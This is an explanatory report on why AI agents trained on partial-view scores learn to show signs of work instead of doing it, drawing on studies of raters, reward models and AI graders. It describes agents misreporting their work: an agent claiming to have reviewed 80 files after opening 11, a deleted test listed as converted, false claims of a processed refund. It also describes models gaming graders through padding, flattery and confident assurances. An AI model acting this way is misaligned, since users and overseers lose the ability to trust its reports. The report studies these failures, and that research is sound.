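# Incentives for AI agents to perform visible activity rather than useful work

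## What counts as visible activity, and how agents are trained

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a file editor. Developers train agents partly on scores, and the people and AI systems that give the scores often see only part of the work. Agents may then learn to produce signs of work, such as progress messages, long summaries and claims of completion, whether or not the user gets the result they asked for.

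In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Fortune, July 2026), Nolan reports an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check 80 files one by one, point out any problems and fix those it could. According to the article, the agent declared all 80 files done and supplied a full report to back this up, but the user found on closer inspection that it had opened only 11.

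The task, the transcript, the work report and the result are different things. The task is what the user asked for, in this case a review of 80 files. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run, and here it would show that the agent opened 11 files. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its last message to the user. In this case, the agent reported reviewing all 80 files. The result is the state of the files afterwards, with 69 never opened and any faults in them uncorrected.

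In practice, the work report matters most. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, so its report often becomes their main account of what changed. They also point out that the quality of the report can vary independently of the quality of the work. An agent can accurately describe a task it left unfinished or misdescribe what it did on one it finished.

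Fortune got Russell's case second-hand, and no transcript was published, so we can learn little from it about how often this happens or why. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation under controlled conditions. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files and then checked the tool calls. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the agent through any tool, including a text search or a helper agent. This generous rule answers the objection that an agent can inspect a file without formally opening it. Agents still claimed that more than half of the incomplete reviews were complete.

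### Four kinds of visible activity

Visible activity is anything an agent does or says that an evaluator can take as a sign of work, whether or not it advances the task. The evaluator is the paid rater, user or AI grader who scores the work. The term covers four behaviours, some worse than others.

Progress signals show that an agent is moving through a task. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a session from real coding traffic in which the agent ended with a list of completed phases, such as adding a settings migration and updating the strategy registry, each marked with a green tick. A list like this can be entirely true, but it shows only that the steps took place, not that they worked.

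Reassurance is a confident statement about the outcome that goes beyond what the agent has checked. Yang and colleagues describe a user whose database was failing with missing-table errors. The agent added code to create the tables and said, without checking, that this would ensure they existed when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code split its database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with one, so none of the commands ran.

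Busywork consists of steps or documents that look productive but do not bring the requested result closer, such as running the same check again when nothing has changed. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a training method for software agents, can include a scoring criterion against "repeated ineffective validation". Other cases are harder to judge. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) had instructed his coding agent to write a test for every new behaviour that users would see. The agent wrote 113 new tests, covering tournaments, song battles, badges and other features, but none for submitting a post. Those tests may well have been useful for the features they covered, but their number was a poor guide to whether the app's basic function was tested.

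Overclaiming means reporting work, or a degree of completion, that the agent's transcript contradicts. The 80-file report is one example, and the session with the green ticks contains a smaller one. The last phase listed in that session's summary was "Integration Tests Converted", but the agent had failed to convert one test and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before the summary but left it out of the summary item.

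Overclaiming is easy to confuse with hallucination, the general term for false statements by language models. Researchers judge a hallucination against the input or facts about the world. Smyth and colleagues judge an overclaim against tool records already in the agent's context, so the agent had the information it needed to get the statement right. Sycophancy is more similar to overclaiming. Defined broadly as telling people what they want to hear, it would include much reassurance. But research on sycophancy mostly concerns models that echo a user's stated opinion, and a user who hands over 80 files hasn't stated one.

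Communication about the work can still be useful. Yang and colleagues note that developers who hand off a task and come back later use progress updates and change summaries to decide what to review, accept or investigate. An agent that resumes the work in a new session depends on the same records. A message that said "I read 11 of the 80 files and stopped" would also be visible activity, but it would have been the most useful sentence in the report. Smyth and colleagues would class it as an admission.

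### How agents are trained

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that continues a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then moves on to the governor of Florida and unrelated executive orders. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses, which trains it to answer.

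The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new responses. They then train the main model to earn high scores. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". It stands in for what people want, and the model can learn to raise it in ways that people would not endorse.

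Some tasks can be checked automatically instead. A mathematical answer can be compared with a known one, and code is usually checked with a set of tests. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes this at scale for an agent. The model's developers collected real bug reports and feature requests, together with the code changes that resolved them, and used them to build over 10,000 environments where an agent can work and a program can test the result. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and should continue to pass.

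The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training uses how far each attempt's score is above or below the group's average. If three of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.375. Each passing attempt then gets a push of +0.625, and each failing one a push of −0.375. The push applies to the text the model generated during the attempt, but not to what the tools returned. In a passing run, progress messages and the closing summary therefore get the same push as the edit that fixed the bug. Smyth and colleagues make a similar point that giving one score to a whole run can reinforce behaviour that nobody has checked. They add that this does not by itself favour overclaiming, but would if successful-looking reports earned reward when the work was incomplete.

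Many tasks, such as building a web page or writing a planning document, have no single right answer. For these, developers increasingly use an AI grader with a rubric, a list of written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model assesses each criterion and the results are combined into one number, which extends training to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the grader. The rubrics for web development tasks in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) averaged 25.9 items each, covering function, content, visual quality, layout, user experience and technical quality.

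One model usually passes through several of these regimes. GLM-5 went through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and a general stage aimed partly at making its responses empathetic and natural. The general stage mixed fixed rules, trained reward models and AI graders. Its developers acknowledge that trained reward models are easier to exploit through "superficial patterns". They also added answers by human experts because training on model-written answers alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose. An agent's habits in reporting on its coding may therefore come from a stage unrelated to code.

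### What each evaluator sees

The table lists what each kind of evaluator typically receives. Its narrowest entry comes from *ProCAP* (2026), a training method in which an AI grader scores an agent's turns one at a time.

| Evaluator | Basis for the score | Usually out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater or reward model in standard RLHF | The text of the responses | Whether the actions described in a response took place |
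| Test suite | The final state of the files | The steps taken, and everything the agent told the user |
| AI grader of a finished web page | Source code and screenshots | Anything that appears only after a click |
| AI grader of single turns (*ProCAP*) | One turn and at most five turns before it | The earlier history and everything that follows |
| User | The agent's messages and the delivered product | Most individual tool calls |
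| AI agent acting as evaluator | The whole codebase, which it can run | Faults it does not test for |

An agent can't change the result of a test suite by ending with a cheerful message. But tests can't distinguish an honest fix from one the agent copied from the internet. Evaluators that are able to check the work also don't always do so. When the Qwen Team used an AI agent to evaluate whole software projects, the agent often read the code without running anything and passed code that was plausible but wrong.

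Users know what they wanted, and the Qwen Team considers them the best evaluators of an agent's work. The team collected 125,528 coding sessions by professional engineers to train on their reactions. An AI grader labelled each user reply, using a version of the session that omitted the agent's reasoning and longer tool outputs. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team attributes the imbalance to users moving on to their next request when the work is right, but a user who believes a false report also moves on. In one of the team's training methods, the model still learns to imitate the neutral stretches, which could include overclaims that nobody noticed.

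### From impression to habit

The causal claim behind the whole concern has four links:

1. The evaluator sees signs of work, and sees the work itself only in part.
2. The signs raise the score.
3. Training reinforces whatever accompanies higher scores.
4. The resulting habit carries over into use, where it costs the user something.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any one could fail while the others hold. An evaluator that sees only part of the work might still ignore activity that is only for show. A deployed agent might also do poor work for reasons unrelated to how it was scored.

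The partial view is by design and hardly in dispute, but whether signs of work raise the score depends on the grader. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Fortune that human graders were biased towards longer responses and that models learned to keep going. Yang and colleagues cite a trained assistant that began adding notes rating its own answers as helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against this. They also cite a test with the opposite result, in which persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against GPT-4.

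The Qwen Team's work on web pages covers the first three links in the chain in one experiment. When the AI grader judged from source code or screenshots without using the page, the model learned to write increasingly verbose code, which inflated its score. When the grader instead judged recordings of a browser clicking through the page, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. The experiment found padding only in code, and it leaves open whether changing the grader's evidence would affect messages to users in the same way.

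*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's honesty changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers gave false beliefs about this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a task 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when taught that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The run had no safety training, so these are not rates for a released product.

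The hardest link to establish is that behavior learned in training carries over into use, because other factors can also make deployed agents do less than users asked. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints of worse responses to three separate product changes, which the company had resolved by April 20. According to Nolan, one cause was an attempt to make the model more concise. Cost can have a similar effect during training. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told Fortune that developers train models to solve problems without too much computation.

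Pressure to save computation could explain why an agent opens 11 files instead of 80, but not why it claims to have opened 80, since an honest report of 11 would have taken no more computation to write. Smyth and colleagues suggest that evaluators may rate a report that discloses a gap below one that claims completeness, in which case training would penalise the disclosure. Their study did not test this explanation.

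## How human raters and AI graders judge work they cannot fully see

An evaluator who can't check an agent's work has to rely on visible cues: how much the agent did, how much it wrote and how confident it sounded. These cues are useful when good work shows them more often than bad work does, as is often true of effort in human work. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, point out that in services such as health care and legal advice, quality often rises with the time a provider spends on a customer. They cite earlier research suggesting that customers judge a service's quality by how long it takes when the outcome is hard to evaluate.

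Apparent effort is a less reliable guide to an agent's work than to a person's. Long hours are hard for a person to fake, but a model can write a long, confident summary as easily after a bad run as after a good one.

### Judging by effort

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) named the mental rule of thumb that things which took more work are better. They told some people that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem and others that the same poem had taken 18. The second group rated the poem more highly and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it. In another experiment, people compared two paintings and tended to prefer whichever one they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4. Self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.

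The third experiment most closely resembles evaluating an agent. Participants rated a piece of medieval armour from either a sharp or a blurred picture, after hearing that the blacksmith took 15 or 110 hours to make it. The stated hours affected ratings more when the picture was blurred.

FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one project that tried to repeat this work. Ziano and colleagues (2023) reproduced the result for paintings but not for the poem, and a second, revised attempt at the poem experiment was inconclusive. They did not repeat the armour experiment, so the finding most relevant to agents still rests on the original study.

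The habit also depends on what people believe about good work. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. The idea they had in mind affected what they concluded from the artist's effort. By the same logic, a developer who thinks good programmers work quickly might take a long log as a sign of trouble.

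### Watching a service work

Buell and Norton showed people effort on a copy of a travel-booking website, whereas Kruger and colleagues had told people about it. They randomly assigned 266 people to receive results from a simulated flight search at once or after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares supposedly found so far. Everyone received the same list of flights. People who saw the display rated the service's value at 5.36 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Ratings generally fell as the wait got longer, but they were higher with the display at every length.

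In a second experiment, 118 people used two travel sites, one instant and one slow, that returned the same flights at the same prices. With a 60-second wait, 23% preferred the slow site when it showed only a progress bar, compared with 63% when it showed its search. Buell and Norton call this the labour illusion: the appearance of effort is enough to make a service seem more valuable.

To test whether the display had simply convinced people that the site had done more, the researchers showed another group a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, followed by a 30-second wait with only the bar. On average, this group guessed that the service had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the display guessed 28. The group that saw the list still rated the service lower, at 4.49 against 5.13. The ratings followed how much effort people felt the site had made for them,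 and how grateful they felt in return.

A fourth experiment varied the stated number of sources the site searched (3 or 36) but kept the best flight it found the same. The number of sources had no statistically detectable effect on perceived value, while the display did. Buell and Norton conclude that the amount of actual labour didn't matter, which is a little strong for an experiment with 116 people. The display's advantage was clear when the site searched 36 sources (5.16 against 4.47) but small and possibly due to chance when it searched 3 (4.65 against 4.44).

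An agent that posts a running list of its steps gives the user much the same experience, and the user may reasonably prefer that to a progress bar. It becomes a problem when a developer treats the user's rating as a measure of the result, because in these experiments the ratings changed while the result stayed the same.

Making work visible can also improve it. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay ran experiments in food service in which customers and staff could see each other. Customers reported 17.3% higher quality, and service time fell by 13.2%. The higher ratings could partly reflect the labour illusion, but the faster service was a real improvement.

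### Feeling faster

Users can misjudge even their own progress. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

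The slowdown finding may be out of date. In February 2026 METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but it considered the estimate unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it.

If the developers had rated the tools by how much faster they felt they were working, they would have given high ratings to tools that were slowing them down. But the trial did not test what caused that feeling, so it can't show that visible activity did. The developers were also estimating an average effect over many tasks, whereas a rater in RLHF compares individual responses.

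### Confidence and factual errors

Paid raters, by contrast, can often see the whole response but have little time to check it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how such raters judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each response an overall score, and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though a user might care about them more.

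The researchers then tested whether tone affected which errors people noticed. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each group marked a factual error.

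| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends, with crowdworkers finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers had fewer true errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but that doesn't explain why crowdworkers missed so many of the errors in the assertive ones.

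The researchers' own marks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were testing and their sample had about 60 responses or fewer for each instruction. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is large, and several crowdworkers marked each response, so one careless person could not have caused it. The pay suggests that crowdworkers could do little checking. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

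Complex language did not mislead crowdworkers the way confident language did. When the researchers asked models to use technical terms and long words, crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors as when the models used simple language.

Hosking and colleagues also sometimes showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt, as an attention check. Such a response is irrelevant but no less likely to be factually correct, yet crowdworkers marked it as having more factual errors. Their poor opinion of the response seems to have affected how they answered a separate question about it. When developers score agents with a rubric, splitting the judgement into many criteria may therefore give less independent evidence than the number of criteria suggests.

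### AI graders and false success

An AI grader can read a long transcript in seconds, so it should make fewer errors from haste. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether such graders notice when an agent wrongly claims to have finished. The study used recorded runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. In one typical failure, an airline agent told the customer that it had updated a reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database held no record of this. Advani calls this a false success, as distinct from an honest failure, in which the agent admits that it failed or passes the customer to a human.

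GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each graded whether the agent had completed the task, under five different prompts. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best of the 25 combinations of model and prompt scored 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

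Extra information did little to help the graders. Advani gave some of them the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent had not seen, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632. It scored highest, at 0.640, when it read a version of the transcript without the agent's closing message, compared with 0.576 when it read the full transcript. Four of the five graders did better without the closing message, but with only about 100 runs of each kind, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

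The graders also gave an honest failure a worse mark than a failure reported as a success in roughly 70% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the grader and prompt. A perfect grader would have marked both as incomplete. If a developer used these marks as a reward, an agent that had failed would usually score higher by claiming success than by admitting the failure. Smyth and colleagues suggested that this pattern might explain overclaiming.

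Advani attributes the difference to confident closing language, but this can't be the whole explanation. The graders still preferred false successes when the prompt left out the agent's words and showed only the customer's requests and the tool outputs. Something in the actions must have made honest failures look worse. For example, an honest agent may have stopped earlier or transferred the customer.

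A smaller test isolates the effect of wording better. Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to sound like confident completions and left the rest of each run unchanged. This changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

### How much a claim of success is worth

Believing an agent's closing claim can still be a sensible policy. In Advani's data, 8,146 of 9,876 runs succeeded, and 616 of the 1,730 failures ended with a claim of success and no admission of a problem. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, a grader that believed all of these claims would be right about 93% of them.

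The value of the claim depends on how often the agent makes it after failing. By Bayes' rule, hearing the claim multiplies the odds that the task succeeded by

P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure).

If every successful run ends with a claim of success, the claim multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by 1 divided by the share of failed runs that also claim success. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, so its claim multiplies the odds by about 7.7. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, so its claim multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. If training taught an agent to claim success after every run, the multiplier would fall to 1 and the grader would learn nothing from the claim.

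The setting may matter as much as the model. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the database. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani treats this difference as something to investigate further, since telecom was the only setting where the customer could check and may have differed in other ways.

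### Does a long list of actions also mislead?

Advani ran a second test on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps for shopping, payments and music. In this test, the agents finished by recording a status in a database instead of writing to a customer. The graders saw only the sequence of the agent's calls to the apps, sometimes with the task or a checklist. Advani concludes that the graders took longer and more complex sequences as evidence of success, whether or not the agent had changed anything.

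This would be the closest parallel to the effort heuristic, but the evidence is weaker than for closing language. The test set contained only failures, half of them false successes and half honest ones. A perfect grader would have marked them all as failures and scored about 0.5, so GPT-4o's best score of 0.537 is weak evidence of whether it could recognise a completed task. Sonnet 4.5's scores are more informative because they were far enough below 0.5 to show that it rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. It scored 0.368 from the calls alone and 0.274 with a checklist explaining that an agent can't complete a task that requires a change by only reading data, so the checklist did not correct the problem.

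All of these graders are now well behind the strongest models. Newer graders may do better, particularly if they can inspect the database directly instead of reading about it.

### What persuasion can and cannot do

People and AI graders both reject some responses that only sound good. In Hosking and colleagues' attention check, crowdworkers gave the response to the wrong prompt a lower rating more than 97% of the time. AI graders also rejected the persuasive but empty responses that Yang and colleagues describe. But attacks built around a particular structure did better on the same benchmark, so that result doesn't show that the grader was hard to fool in general.

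Assurances seem more persuasive when they accompany plausible content. Yang and colleagues also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI grader without making the predictions more accurate. Similarly, the crowdworkers easily spotted responses about the wrong thing but missed factual errors in confident responses that were on topic.

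Most agent reports are of this second kind. A report on an unfinished code review is relevant, detailed and often largely correct, but it may misstate how many files the agent read. Neither a careful rater nor a capable model can check that number from the report alone. When Smyth and colleagues used an AI grader to classify such reports, they gave it a separate list of the files the agent had and had not touched.

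People and AI graders fail here for partly different reasons. The crowdworkers could have looked up the facts, but their pay covered very little time for it. Advani's graders had the transcript, and in some tests the full task specification, but used them poorly. The transcripts contained usable evidence, since a simple program trained on labelled examples to recognise word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. More time might help a human rater, while an AI grader may need training on false successes or direct access to the result.

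## How reward models turn raters' impressions into a training score

During reinforcement learning, a model produces far more outputs than people can score, so in RLHF a reward model trained on people's ratings scores them instead. Raters' habits therefore affect the agent through the reward model, which may reproduce or exaggerate them.

### From comparisons to scores

The reward model takes a prompt and one output and returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that the outputs raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

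P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 raises this to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

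The score records how appealing an output was overall, but not why. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, no matter how many developers collect. A feature that merely accompanies good work can look the same in the data as one that makes the work good.

Suppose output A has quality 0.8 and no display, while output B has quality 0.6 and a polished summary that adds 0.3 to the impression it makes, for a total of 0.9. B leads by 0.1, and σ(0.1) is about 0.525, so raters prefer B only about 52.5% of the time. A reward model that predicts these raters' preferences perfectly will score B 0.1 higher than A. If the policy, which is the model that developers are training, learns to maximise this score, it will produce B every time, and users will always get the worse output.

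### How a slight bias becomes a habit

In the example, the raters are close to indifferent, and the reward model's scores accurately reflect that. The problem arises because training maximises the score, which favours B however small its lead is.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the penalty's strength, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the example works out as follows.

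| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of outputs that are B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |

With β at 1, the policy produces B exactly as often as raters prefer it. As the penalty gets weaker, the policy comes to produce B almost every time, even though raters still prefer it only slightly. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in one of their experiments, but its effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so the table doesn't show what a real training run would do.

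Training approaches this result in small steps. If half the attempts in a group are A and half are B, the average score is 0.85. Each B scores 0.05 above the average and each A scores 0.05 below it, so training makes B slightly more likely and A slightly less likely. Random disagreements between raters largely cancel out when the reward model learns from many comparisons, but a bias that raters share remains and pushes the policy the same way whenever the display appears.

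### Length

The best-documented bias of this kind is towards long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of comparisons and found a mild preference for length. In WebGPT, a set of human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for technical answers ranked by upvotes and 63.1% for a set of synthetic comparisons.

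The reward models relied on length much more than this. Among answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. To find out why, the researchers tracked the reward model's predictions during training. Its predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. Raters had preferred the longer answer in most of the pairs it predicted confidently, and its confident mistakes usually favored the longer answer. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn from data in which most other patterns were hard to learn.

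Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. The researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. In this comparison, only 2% of the score improvement remained for WebGPT, about 27% for the synthetic data, and 53% for the technical answers, which were already close to the maximum length before training.

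In another test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. AI judges made these comparisons and may have favoured length themselves. Padding alone can't explain the result, though, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the formula's average of 118 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive filler and led the policy to write more descriptive answers. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful to readers.

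### Lists, bold text and vague claims

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of answers that differed in only one formatting feature. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. Results varied between evaluators. For example, the reward model ArmoRM preferred bold text 98% of the time but was almost neutral about lists and preferred answers without links.

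The researchers also measured how little data it takes to create such a bias. They trained a reward model on comparisons with no lists in any answer, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

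Policies exploited these biases most when they kept producing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round of this training on 20,000 prompts, a policy used the favoured formatting about as much as one trained on a fixed set of 60,000, and further rounds increased its use. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

People may find lists easier to read, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared four reward models and three AI graders with people on the same pairs of answers. They used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

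The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure nearly as much, so they disagreed least on that feature, about 15% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

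Part of the cause was in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, which is a small imbalance to produce such a large disagreement.

The finding about vagueness may matter most for work reports. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters penalise them less. A report that an agent "improved error handling throughout" gives a rater less to check than one that names three functions and the tests for each. But the study covered only single questions in English, and the vague answers concerned scientific topics.

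### Flattery and agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether sycophancy comes from raters' comparisons. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

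No feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of about 0.24, more than twice B's lead in the example. An effect that seems minor in the data could therefore strongly influence a policy that maximises the score.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for truthful answers and for persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This happened much less often when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but still 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a related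 reward model to choose each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

The difference between a bare correction and an explained one may also apply to agents' work reports. An agent that writes only "I did not finish the review" gives the evaluator little beyond an unwelcome fact. If reward models score these reports as they scored the corrections, an honest agent would score better by also explaining what it had finished and what remained.

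Sycophancy also has sources other than reward models. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models with only pretraining rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version from a later stage did so. The later stages include fine-tuning on example responses, which comes before preference training and could teach the habit without a reward model.

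It is also unclear how much people want to be flattered. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive the responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly addressed this by asking people to choose between responses. People and reward models each preferred the more flattering response about half the time, while AI graders preferred it 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI graders could therefore increase the reward for flattery.

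### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw this kind of failure in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

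OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable responses. It believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

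OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not publish a test that isolated the thumbs-up signal. Its explanation fits the research on reward models, but the episode isn't enough to determine how much of the change came from user ratings.

The failure to catch the problem is better documented. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users liked.

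### Which biases can developers remove?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, and then tried to correct them without retraining. Their method uses the list of numbers, h, by which a reward model represents an output internally. To correct a bias against expressions of doubt, for example, they compared the average h for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" with the average for the same answers without those words. The difference gives a direction, p, associated with doubt. They then removed that component before the model computed its score:

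h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The number α sets how much of the component to remove, and 1 removes all of it. The method worked for some biases but not others.

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Much weaker in both directions |
| Expressions of doubt | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with doubt | Weaker in all five models |
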